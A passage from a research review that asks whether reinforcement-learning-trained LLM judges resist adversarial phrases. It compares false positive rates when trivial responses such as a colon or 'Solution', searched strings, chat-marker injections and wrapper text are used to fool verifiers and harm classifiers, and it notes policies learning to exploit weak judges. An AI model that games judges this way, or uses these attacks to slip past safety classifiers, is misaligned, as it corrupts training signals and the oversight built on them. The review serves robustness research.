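J1's reward is all or nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges that give scores from 0 to 9, and their reward gives partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − true score)² / 81

The divisor is the square of the largest possible error, 9. An invalid score earns −1. A larger model supplied the "true" scores.

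If a response deserves a score of 2 but contains a phrase that makes the judge give it a 9, the reward is 1 − 49/81 = 0.40. If the judge resists the phrase and gives the response a 3, the reward is 1 − 1/81 = 0.99. Resisting the phrase raises the reward by 0.59, but if only one training response in 1,000 contains it, the average reward rises by only about 0.0006. Correcting one-point errors on 5% of ordinary responses would raise the average by the same amount.

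One in 1,000 is also a generous assumption, because most of the strings an attacker could use never appear in the training data. A judge that is vulnerable to those strings earns the same training reward as one that resists them. Developers can reward resistance by adding attacked examples to the training data.

GRPO complicates the calculation because it rescales the rewards within each group. If the judge scores the attacked response eight times and gives it one 3 and seven 9s, the 3 gets an advantage of 2.65 and each 9 gets −0.38, which pushes the judge strongly towards the 3. But the push is just as strong when the judge gives one 2 and seven 3s to an ordinary response worth 2, and there are 999 ordinary responses for every attacked one. If the phrase works all eight times, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that group, so this kind of training has the least effect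 on the phrases that work most reliably.

Reinforcement learning also contributes more to some judges than to others. The main reasoning judges in this study first learned, through supervised learning, to imitate the larger model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning then helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. They also trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, and policies trained against those judges learned to exploit them.

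### Reasons to expect more robust judges

One argument for robustness is that a trained judge has a narrower task. A chat model has learned to act on the requests it reads, whereas a judge only has to reach a verdict, so stray text in a response may affect it less. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in two of their fine-tuned judges. Prompting these judges to assess one aspect, such as factual accuracy, gave much the same results as their usual prompts, so instructions apparently had little effect on them.

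That might protect a judge from hidden commands, but many adversarial phrases contain no command, and the same judges were easily swayed by appearances. Training a judge on a narrow task can also narrow its competence. On mathematics problems, all the judges that Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on older models' responses were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on newer models' responses. The argument would be stronger if a trained judge resisted meaningless phrases better than its base model did with the same prompt. If it resisted only commands, the argument would not apply to phrases that contain no command.

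Another argument is that RL-trained judges usually reason before giving a verdict, and a judge that works through a problem should detect when a response contains no solution. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made them more consistent under every bias tested, and raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% for the bias towards longer answers. But prompted judges can reason too, so this is not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

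Rewarding only correct verdicts can make a judge's checking worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the reasons given by human experts also appeared in a judge's explanation. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, this score fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict raised the score to 0.37.

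If checking protects RL-trained judges, they should lose their advantage when they have to answer without reasoning. Their reasoning about an attacked response should also mention that the phrase adds nothing or that the solution is missing. A judge that reasons at length and then accepts an empty response would be evidence against this explanation.

RL-trained judges also learn from their own errors, whereas supervised learning and DPO mostly use judgments written in advance. If a judge overrates confident openings during training, it loses reward and becomes less likely to repeat the mistake. The drop in J1's position bias shows that this can work. However, training this way only corrects errors that come up in training, and only if the judge sometimes avoids them.

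To test whether learning from errors helps, one could train two copies of the same model on the same examples, one with RL and the other with fine-tuning, and include irrelevant phrases in some of the examples. If it helps, the RL-trained copy should resist such phrases better than the fine-tuned one, including phrases it has never seen. Equal resistance would suggest that the robustness comes from the examples rather than from RL.

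### Reasons to expect no gain, or a new weakness

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts also reinforces its use of any cue that helps it reach them. Suppose half the responses in a training set are correct, and that 70% of the correct ones but only 30% of the wrong ones open by announcing a step-by-step solution. A judge that accepts every response with this opening and rejects the rest will be right 70% of the time. On problems too hard for the judge to solve, that is better than guessing, so training will reinforce the habit. The judge may then accept a response that has the opening line but no solution.

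Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a similar shift in their judges' explanations. When rewarded only for their verdicts, the judges stopped checking carefully and relied on superficial cues that earned nearly the same reward. If relying on such cues makes a judge vulnerable to adversarial phrases, its false positive rate should rise during reinforcement learning even as its clean accuracy improves, and the phrases that work should resemble common features of correct responses. If the false positive rate fell with no attacked examples in the training data, that would count against this explanation.

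Adversarial phrases can target a judge's reasoning itself. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", influenced the verdicts of reasoning models. According to Zhou and colleagues, when such a phrase sits between two responses, the judge takes the second as a correction of the first.

*SLMJury* (2026) suggests that each extra token of reasoning gives a manipulative prompt another chance to steer a weak judge. However, the study varied the persona in the judge's instructions, not the text of the response, and its strongest judge was hardly affected. The clearest evidence of steering would be a phrase that succeeds more often with the judge's reasoning on than off. If reasoning consistently lowers the success rate, the concern is misplaced.

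A trained judge may also keep the weaknesses of its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based reward models favoured words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. The base models had shown the same difference before this training.

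The gap narrowed early in training but had not closed after 77,000 preference pairs, and the researchers estimate that closing it takes about 100,000. J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs, though with a different method. These results show that a base model's tendencies can persist through a good deal of preference training, though they concern values rather than adversarial phrases.

If weaknesses to phrases persist in the same way, phrases found on a base model should also work on judges trained from it, and judges with the same base model should tend to fail on the same phrases. If the base model's phrases stop working, only an adaptive attack on the trained judge can show whether training removed the weakness or just changed which phrases exploit it.

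## Fixed-phrase tests of trained and zero-shot judges

The most direct test of these arguments would use meaningless phrases to attack a judge trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. A search of preprints found no such test of J1, RM-R1, JudgeLRM or DeepSeek-GRM, which are all judges of this kind, though one may exist. For now, the closest evidence comes from decision models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, and from judges that developers fine-tuned without it.

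### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested typed decision models, a class that includes Jev. They assembled 862 questions with known answers, on tasks such as content moderation and customer support, then searched for changes to each question's material that would mislead Jev without altering the right answer. The twelve kinds of change included synonyms, reordered options, irrelevant background, bad arguments and direct commands. A review removed the cases in which the right answer had changed, leaving 5,586 attacked questions. The researchers gave these to other models without searching for new changes.

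A comparison of two versions of decider-2b, a small open model, isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The newer version, v10, is the same as v8 except for an added stage of reinforcement learning that rewards calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. On the 4,380 attacked questions usable for both versions, the attacks reversed 45.7% of correct answers both before and after this stage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, so even a modest benefit is unlikely.

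Of the twelve attacks, irrelevant background is the closest to a meaningless phrase. It fooled v8 in 79.3% of cases and v10 in 77.9%.

In the other comparison, a model called StartLux gained both reinforcement learning and the ability to reason before answering. Attacks on it then succeeded 2.6 points more often, and either change could be responsible. The whole increase came from injected commands, whose success rate rose by 7.5 points.

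Jev's developer, TypeSafe, used reinforcement learning to calibrate the model's decisions, but short suffixes still flipped 43% of its answers in *FlipJev*. Rewarding a model for accurate answers is therefore not enough to make it immune. The training may still have helped, but there is no version of Jev without this training to compare it with.

These results fit how rewards work, since a model gets no extra reward for resisting misleading additions if its training questions contain none. But the evidence is indirect, because most of these models, unlike J1 and its relatives, do not reason before answering. Hu and colleagues also tailored most of their changes to a single question and searched for them only on Jev, so they did not test universal phrases or attack the other models directly.

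### Ten trivial responses

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest replacement test of actual judges, using ten responses that contain no answer. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are openers, such as "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and one of the ten as the entire response, and had to label the response as matching the reference or not.

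The questions came from three math test sets, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems), and two that cover many subjects, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. The five sets contain 18,252 questions in total, so each judge gave more than 180,000 verdicts, and every "yes" was a mistake.

The table leaves out the judges that Zhao and colleagues hardened against such phrases. The average weights each dataset equally, and the last column shows the highest rate for any one phrase on any one dataset.

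| Judge | Training in judging | Average false positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| o1 | None | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier | Fine-tuned | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | Fine-tuned | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | None | 66.8% | 90.9% |
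| Llama 3 8B | None | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The most resistant judge in the table, Multi-sub RM, was also released as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR. Despite that name, it was trained by supervised fine-tuning, so its result is evidence for training models to judge, not for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues describe General-Verifier and Omni-Judge as fine-tuned for the task but give no further detail. Nothing in the paper identifies any of the three as RL-trained.

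OpenAI trained o1, one of the prompted models, by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. It did better on average than GPT-4o, an earlier model without that training, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to reinforcement learning. On 37.3% of the arithmetic questions, o1 still accepted a response that only promised to solve the problem step by step.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Subramanian found low rates for current frontier models, though in a different test, which suggests that newer prompted judges might do better than those in the table.

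### Multi-sub RM and its base model

The most informative comparison for Multi-sub RM is with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning cut the average false positive rate by a factor of about 11, from 12.6% to 1.1%. A comparison with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would suggest a factor of 60, and one with o1 a factor of five or six.

The two judges used slightly different prompts. Both were instructed to check whether the final answer matches the reference, and to answer "no" if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The prompted model often accepted an empty response even though these instructions required it to reject one.

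Multi-sub RM also judged ordinary responses accurately, so its low rate did not come from rejecting everything. Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on 500 such responses with their own, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Multi-sub RM scored 0.91 and its base model 0.80. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare answers with a reference, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.1% to 95.0%, and on a harder version from 80.2% to 82.5%.

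It is less clear why the training worked. The 160,000 training examples paired questions with responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labeled which responses were correct. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself accepts two-thirds of the trivial responses. The judge trained on its labels is far more resistant, although it might have been expected to pick up the same weakness.

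One possible explanation is that the teacher's weakness rarely showed in the training data. A model answering exam questions usually writes a solution, and the teacher grades real solutions well, with an agreement of 0.88 with the researchers' own verdicts. The student may have learned only to compare a final answer with a reference, and a colon contains no final answer. This would support the argument that a narrower task makes a judge less sensitive to stray text. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require checking how many near-empty responses the 160,000 examples contain and how the teacher labelled them.

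Multi-sub RM's resistance also varied by dataset. Its average error rate was at most 0.1% on the three mathematics datasets but 5.2% on NaturalReasoning, where a blank space, a colon and the opener "Thought process:" each fooled it on about 11% of questions. Its base model averaged 15.2% on NaturalReasoning, so training reduced the error threefold there, compared with more than 200-fold on MATH.

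NaturalReasoning's reference answers are often long explanations, which are harder to compare with a response than a number is. This is a more likely cause than the lack of NaturalReasoning examples in the judge's training data. That lack may contribute, but the training data did not come from the mathematics datasets either.

### The other fine-tuned judges

Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, provides a looser comparison. Its average rate was 14.3%, against 76.9% for the prompted Llama model, but the two judges had very different prompts. Omni-Judge's prompt includes a complete example of grading a student's wrong answer, while the prompted model had no example. Some of the improvement could come from that example.

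General-Verifier's average of 9.7% is a little better than the prompted Qwen 7B model's, but the average obscures large differences between responses. On competition mathematics, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5% of the time, but it accepted "Solution" on only 0.1% of the same questions. The first two responses account for 93% of its errors on that dataset.

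For a policy in training, the highest rate matters more than the average, because the policy only needs to find one response that works. By that measure, General-Verifier is about as vulnerable as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, even though the latter's average is seven times higher. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge both have a higher maximum rate than the prompted Qwen 7B model.

General-Verifier and Omni-Judge were also weaker judges of ordinary responses. Their agreement with human verdicts was 0.70 and 0.81, respectively. On VerifyBench they scored 67.7% and 80.2%, while the prompted Qwen 7B model scored 89.1%.

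An accurate judge can still be vulnerable to adversarial phrases. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, almost the same as Multi-sub RM, but accepted 60 times as many trivial responses.

### Phrases found by searching on other models

Ten hand-written responses are a small sample of what a policy might write. Li and colleagues enlarged the sample by searching for short strings that general-purpose models are likely to produce at the start of an answer. They ran the search on six prompted judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then tried the strings on specialised judges, including the three fine-tuned judges in Zhao and colleagues' test.

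They measured the share of questions on which at least one string worked, using four of the five datasets that Zhao and colleagues used. The table gives the lowest and highest dataset results for the replacement tests and the average for the append test.

| Judge | Any of the ten hand-written responses | Any string found by searching | Any string appended to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 14–93% | 79–100% | 3.5% |
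| Multi-sub RM | 0–0.6% | 2–11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 79–98% | 100% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 28–99% | 69–100% | 27.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 0–0.3% | 49–100% | 58.1% |
| General-Verifier | 0–0.02% | 0–4% | Not tested |

The replacement results confirm the large gap between Multi-sub RM and its base model. Multi-sub RM failed on at most 11% of questions when tested with strings that fooled the prompted base model on most of them. This is stronger evidence than the ten responses, since the searched strings are far more numerous and varied. But Li and colleagues never searched for strings that fool Multi-sub RM, so the result shows only that training stopped most of the strings found on the base model from working.

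For the append test, Li and colleagues took the correct answer to a different question, presented it as the final answer in a short sentence, and added one of the strings. The judge therefore had a definite wrong answer to compare with the reference. Without the string, no judge accepted more than 2% of these answers.

Appending was much less effective than replacement for every judge given both tests, so there were few errors for training to prevent. Multi-sub RM accepted none of the 200 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Its base model accepted seven (3.5%). The difference is in the same direction as before, but small.

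These append rates are also any-of-K rates, which count an attack as successful if any one of K strings works. K is about 830 for Omni-Judge and Multi-sub RM and between 344 and 531 for most of the prompted judges, so a single string would succeed much less often.

### How Omni-Judge fails

Omni-Judge did worse in the append test than any prompted judge, so training in judging evidently doesn't protect against every kind of string. Most of the strings that fooled it imitate the hidden markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat. A judge that reads such a marker inside a response may treat the text after it as a new turn rather than as part of the student's work.

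In a test using strings from model families other than Llama, Li and colleagues discarded every string that contained a special marker, a speaker's role, a label such as "reference answer" or a verdict word, to check how much such strings mattered. Omni-Judge's false positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while the rate for Qwen3-30B, a prompted judge, fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single ordinary word that people use to begin a reply made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of responses, depending on the dataset.

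Removing chat markers from responses before passing them to the judge should help Omni-Judge a great deal, but Li and colleagues tried this only on Qwen3-30B, where it made no difference. The same approach won't work for ordinary words, because good answers contain them too.

Trained judges may also keep the weaknesses of their base models. Strings found on Llama models fooled Omni-Judge, which was fine-tuned from a Llama model, on 99.1% of questions. Strings found on other model families fooled it on 30.4%, even though there were more than twice as many of these strings. This gap is consistent with fine-tuning having left much of the Llama model's behaviour in place.

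Multi-sub RM shows the same pattern, but more weakly. Strings from its own family, Qwen, worked on 4.8% of questions, while strings from other families worked on 1.5%. Training removed most of the inherited weakness in Multi-sub RM but little of it in Omni-Judge. The two judges differ in base model, training data and prompt, so this comparison does not show why.

Searching on Omni-Judge itself was surprisingly unproductive. It produced 526 strings that changed a verdict, but 491 of them contained the reference answer to at least one test question, so accepting them could be correct. Each of the remaining 35 worked on only one question. The method collects strings that a model is likely to write, and Omni-Judge is likely to write plausible answers, not chat markers. A different search method might do better.

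### Why the two tests disagree about two judges

General-Verifier and Omni-Judge look safe against the ten hand-written responses in Li and colleagues' test but unsafe in Zhao and colleagues' test. On MATH, for example, Zhao and colleagues report that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of questions, while Li and colleagues report that it accepted none of the ten responses, including the blank space, on any question. The corresponding figures for Omni-Judge are 49.4% and 0.01%.

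The difference in counting should have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues count a question if any of the ten responses works, so their rate should be at least as high as Zhao and colleagues' rate for a single response.

The prompts don't explain the difference either. The two papers print identical prompts for General-Verifier and take Omni-Judge's prompt from its developers.

Li and colleagues also leave out questions on which the judge had accepted an ordinary wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues tested 933 competition problems, and General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of them, or about 812. Each of Li and colleagues' rates is based on at least 887 questions, so if they started with the same 933 problems, they left out at most 46. Even if General-Verifier had accepted the phrase on all 46, it would still have accepted it on 766 of the remaining 887, or 86%, whereas Li and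 colleagues report 0%.

The most likely explanation is where in the output they read the verdict. They compare how likely the judge is to produce "yes" or "no" as its first word, and their settings limit the output to five tokens. This works for judges that answer in one word, such as Multi-sub RM, and the two papers' results for that judge largely agree. But General-Verifier is prompted to reason step by step and give its decision at the end. Omni-Judge first writes out what it identifies as the student's final answer, then states whether that answer is equivalent to the reference.

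Reading only the first word would miss any mistake that these judges make while writing. In one of their training runs, Li and colleagues saw General-Verifier make up an answer for a response that had none and then approve it. Zhao and colleagues extracted the decision from the judge's completed output, so their figures probably better reflect how the two judges behave in use.

Li and colleagues do not discuss the disagreement, and they report that the decision appeared at the first token in all 2,200 cases they checked, so the explanation remains an inference. If it is right, General-Verifier's rates of under 4% are weak evidence of its robustness, and Omni-Judge's high rates in the same test are also uncertain.

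### Judges of open-ended work

Every question in these two tests has a reference answer. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* covers a wider range of tasks, including translation, summarisation and code, and compares ten judges under seven attacks. Its results are much less favourable to trained judges.

The measure needs some explanation. Judges in the scoring test give marks out of ten, and an attack may also change the quality of the response. The researchers therefore subtract the change in quality, as measured on a scale from 0 to 1 by an automatic comparison with a good answer:

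adjusted rise = (score after − score before) / 10 − (quality after − quality before)

If an attack raises the score from 3 to 5 while quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the adjusted rise is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Any adjusted rise above zero counts as a success, so an attack can succeed without changing the score if it makes the response slightly worse. Counting these cases is defensible, since a worse response should get a lower score, but it produces high success rates.

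By this measure, attacks succeeded about equally often against general-purpose judges (75.6%) and judges fine-tuned for the task (75.5%). The average adjusted rise was about twice as large for the fine-tuned judges, at 0.28 compared with 0.13. If quality stayed the same, these rises would correspond to 2.8 and 1.3 marks out of ten.

Results differed widely between judges, which the averages don't show. Attacks succeeded least often against JudgeLM-13B, a fine-tuned judge with 13 billion parameters. Their success rate against it was 62.3%, the lowest for any of the ten judges, but it varied from 27% to 96% depending on the attack. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate was 76.7%. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the average adjusted rise in its scores was only 0.12. Models built for reasoning did not do consistently better, and attacks on one of them, gpt-oss-120B,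 succeeded 92.1% of the time.

The paper did not test JudgeLM-13B's base model and states that it therefore cannot attribute the judge's result to training. The lack of base-model results also weakens the comparison between fine-tuned and general-purpose judges. If the fine-tuned judges started from weaker models, training might have helped them and still left them no better than the general-purpose judges.

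The attacks also differ from those in the other tests, as most of the fixed ones insert commands, fake completions or fabricated reasoning. A judge could learn to ignore a colon and still be misled by a false explanation of why a response deserves full marks. When the researchers transferred universal phrases, using the search method from Raina and colleagues' experiment, the average adjusted rise was negative for all four judges in a translation test. Such phrases seem to transfer poorly between models, as they did in 2024.

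The type of task may matter as much as the type of judge. In a pairwise test of four judges, they failed to prefer the good answer over an attacked bad one 74.0% of the time for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries. For logic, mathematics and factual recall, the rate was 28% to 31%. These failures include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack, so the gap partly reflects how hard summaries are to judge. Still, Multi-sub RM's training may not work as well for a judge of essays, which has no reference answer to compare against.

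The researchers also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba. Standard attacks had little effect on it, but in a single case it scored a flawed response much higher after the researchers adapted their attack to the service.

### Judges of harmful content

Safety researchers use judges to decide whether a model's response is harmful. An attacker in this setting wants the judge to miss the harm. A 2026 comparison used 596 human-labelled responses to test three prompted models and a classifier trained for this task. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, though 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. The prompted models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, depending on the model.

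The researchers then added harmless-looking text around otherwise unchanged harmful responses. These additions changed the prompted judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start changed them in 39% to 88% of cases. None of the additions changed the trained classifier's verdict more than 6.7% of the time.

The trained classifier was clearly the most robust judge against fixed additions, but its developers have published its weights, so the researchers could also search for text aimed specifically at it. That attack changed the verdict on 21 of 30 harmful responses (70%) that the classifier had confidently identified. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 86%, but even 54% is eight times the highest rate for fixed text.

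## Ablations: reasoning, prompt wording and model size

An RL-trained judge usually differs from a prompted one in more than its training. It also reasons before giving a verdict, has its own prompt, and is often larger or smaller than the models it is compared with. J1 (Whitehouse et al.), for example, starts from a prompt that asks for reasoning and then trains the reasoning and the verdict together.

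A difference in reasoning, prompt wording or model size could be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. If reasoning alone halves a model's false positive rate, an RL-trained judge that reasons will look twice as robust as its base model answering without reasoning, even if the training had no effect. A prompt that omits distracting text, or a base model whose size happens to make it more robust, could also make the RL-trained judge look better.

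Zhao and colleagues varied reasoning, prompt wording and model size in general-purpose judges, using the ten trivial responses from their main test. These judges had not been trained to judge, so the results show how much error rates can change without that training.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main test, the general-purpose judges had to answer "yes" or "no" with no explanation. For the reasoning test, the researchers asked for a step-by-step comparison first (chain-of-thought prompting) and took the majority verdict from five judgments of each response. In a separate test, they kept the one-word answer but removed the question from the prompt. The table gives false positive rates averaged over the five datasets.

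| Prompted judge | Standard prompt | Reasoning and voting | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | Not tested |

Reasoning and voting helped three of the four judges but more than tripled the error rate of Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the most resistant. The test can't separate the effects of reasoning and voting. However, the researchers sampled with little randomness, so the five judgments would often have agreed, and reasoning probably accounts for most of the change.

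Reasoning seems to help more reliably in tests of bias. In one test, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* added an irrelevant remark that one of the two assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. A small Qwen3 judge kept its verdict 89.2% of the time without reasoning and 93.8% with it. Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were less susceptible to several biases than non-reasoning models. However, the Qwen3 judge chose between two complete responses, whereas a judge in the trivial-response test is given one empty response and a correct reference answer.

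Results from mathematics point the other way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared judges that write out their reasoning with classifiers that return only a decision. The reasoning judges, fine-tuned or not, were highly vulnerable to simple patterns, and the classifiers were less so. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, puts the highest attack success rate against the reasoning judges at 77.9%. One proposed explanation is that a classifier has no written reasoning for an attacker to manipulate. But classifiers also learn from a different objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

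### What removing the question does

Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge sees only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 87.6% to 0%. On NaturalReasoning, which has longer reference answers, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B matters more for the question of training, because Multi-sub RM is a fine-tuned version of that model. Fine-tuning lowered the average rate to 1.1%, and removing the question from the untrained model's prompt lowered it to 1.9%. The untrained model did better than the trained one on NaturalReasoning, at 2.3% against 5.2%. The trained model did clearly better on MATH, averaging 0.1% against 6.1% for the untrained model, which accepted the single word "Solution" 22.2% of the time.

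Removing the question is not a general substitute for training. A judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, and Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out only for mathematics. They also don't report how accurate the judges were on ordinary responses with the shortened prompt, so the judges may have rejected more correct answers too.

Smaller differences in wording could also matter. Multi-sub RM's prompt describes the response as the final step of an incomplete solution, a description the general-purpose prompt lacks. The researchers did not try Multi-sub RM's prompt on its base model, so some of the measured improvement may come from the prompt. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a finding that changing only the prompt template can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

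### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on real responses barely agreed with human verdicts (kappa of 0.10), so it was not a useful judge. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five datasets.

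A comparison between a 7-billion-parameter trained judge and a 72-billion-parameter prompted one therefore favours the trained judge from the start. The pattern doesn't carry over to other model families. Llama 3 was about equally vulnerable at 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found the same for Gemma judges under prompt injection, with attacks succeeding 73.8% of the time at 4 billion parameters and 72.3% at 27 billion.

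Subramanian avoided this problem by comparing Kev-4B, a small model trained to make typed decisions, with Qwen3.5-4B, a prompted chat model of the same size. Neither model reasoned before answering. The note endorsing the worse response reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Size and reasoning cannot explain that gap, but the different formats in which the models receive their questions might.

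Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the correct response, from 65.6% to 84.0%. Kev-4B reached at most 68.3% without a reference answer. Subramanian did not repeat the note attack with reasoning on, so it is unclear whether reasoning would also have closed the robustness gap.

### Do large judges solve the problem themselves?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes judge in different ways. The smallest model matches text literally and rejects almost anything that differs from the reference. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters detect loose similarities and accept too much, while those with 7 or 14 billion compare answers properly. The largest models, on this account, solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the response. If their own answer matches the reference, they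 output "yes", even when the response is blank.

The idea that a judge may solve the question itself came from observing Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes did this despite instructions to compare the response with the reference. The researchers rarely saw this behavior in other models. As partial support, they point out that removing the question, which leaves the judge nothing to solve, reduced false positives most in the larger model.

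That is true in percentage points, since the average rate fell by 55 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 11 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the proportional falls were almost identical, at 83% and 85%. If only large judges solved the problem themselves, removing the question should have helped the small one much less.

The reasoning test contains better evidence, which the researchers do not discuss. The table shows false positive rates on the three mathematics datasets, from easiest to hardest, before and after adding reasoning and voting.

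| Prompted judge | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MATH (high school) | AIME (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With reasoning, every judge accepted the most empty responses on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest. This would happen if the judges solved the problems themselves, because they would reach the reference answer more often on easy ones. Reading their written reasoning would show whether they did. If so, the behavior is not limited to large models, since it would also explain Qwen2.5-7B's jump on arithmetic.

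This explanation works much less well for judges that answer immediately. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of competition problems, and it seems unlikely to have solved that many without writing any working. It also accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve.

General-Verifier, one of the fine-tuned judges, doesn't fit the explanation either. It is prompted not to solve the question, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 37.9% of arithmetic problems, 55.2% of high-school problems and 87.0% of competition problems. If its own correct solutions were misleading it, the rate should have fallen as the problems got harder.

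Forming its own view of a question can also protect a judge from persuasive arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that decide legal questions after reading arguments from two sides. The larger models that were harder to persuade seemed to have formed their own views of the question. Having such a view doesn't help a judge check whether a response contains an answer at all.

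### Newer models and reasoning models as game referees

In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models or reasoning models are harder to sway. They had 22 prompted models referee a tabletop role-playing game. Each model read the facts of a scene and a player's description of an action, then decided whether the action required a dice roll.

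The player described the action plainly, claimed expertise, gave an irrelevant argument for why it would succeed, or played down the risk. The right decision was the same whichever wording the player used. Across 5,376 descriptions, the models were wrong on average 3.6% of the time when the player spoke plainly and 17.1% when the player gave an irrelevant argument. Almost all the mistakes let a player skip a required roll.

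Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 failed 18.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the older GPT-5 and 7.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 did slightly better than both.

The study labels only two models as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1 did worst of the four DeepSeek models, but it was also the oldest. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed 10.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the standard version. Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but the results vary by style. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly better at resisting claims of expertise and irrelevant arguments. It did worse overall because it made more mistakes when the player played down the risk (11.6% against 1.4%) or spoke plainly (5.6% against 0.1%).

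The researchers make no claim about model size because developers had not disclosed it for many of the models. The descriptions imitate what players naturally say, so the study doesn't measure resistance to phrases found by an optimised search.

### Trained reasoning judges on tests of style

Reasoning judges look much stronger in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Branch-and-Rethink reward models. To compare two responses, the judge first picks the one to three criteria that matter most for the request, such as factual accuracy or safety, and lists possible problems with each response. It then rereads the responses with those problems in mind and chooses the better one. The researchers trained both steps with GRPO, penalising output in the wrong format much more heavily than wrong choices.

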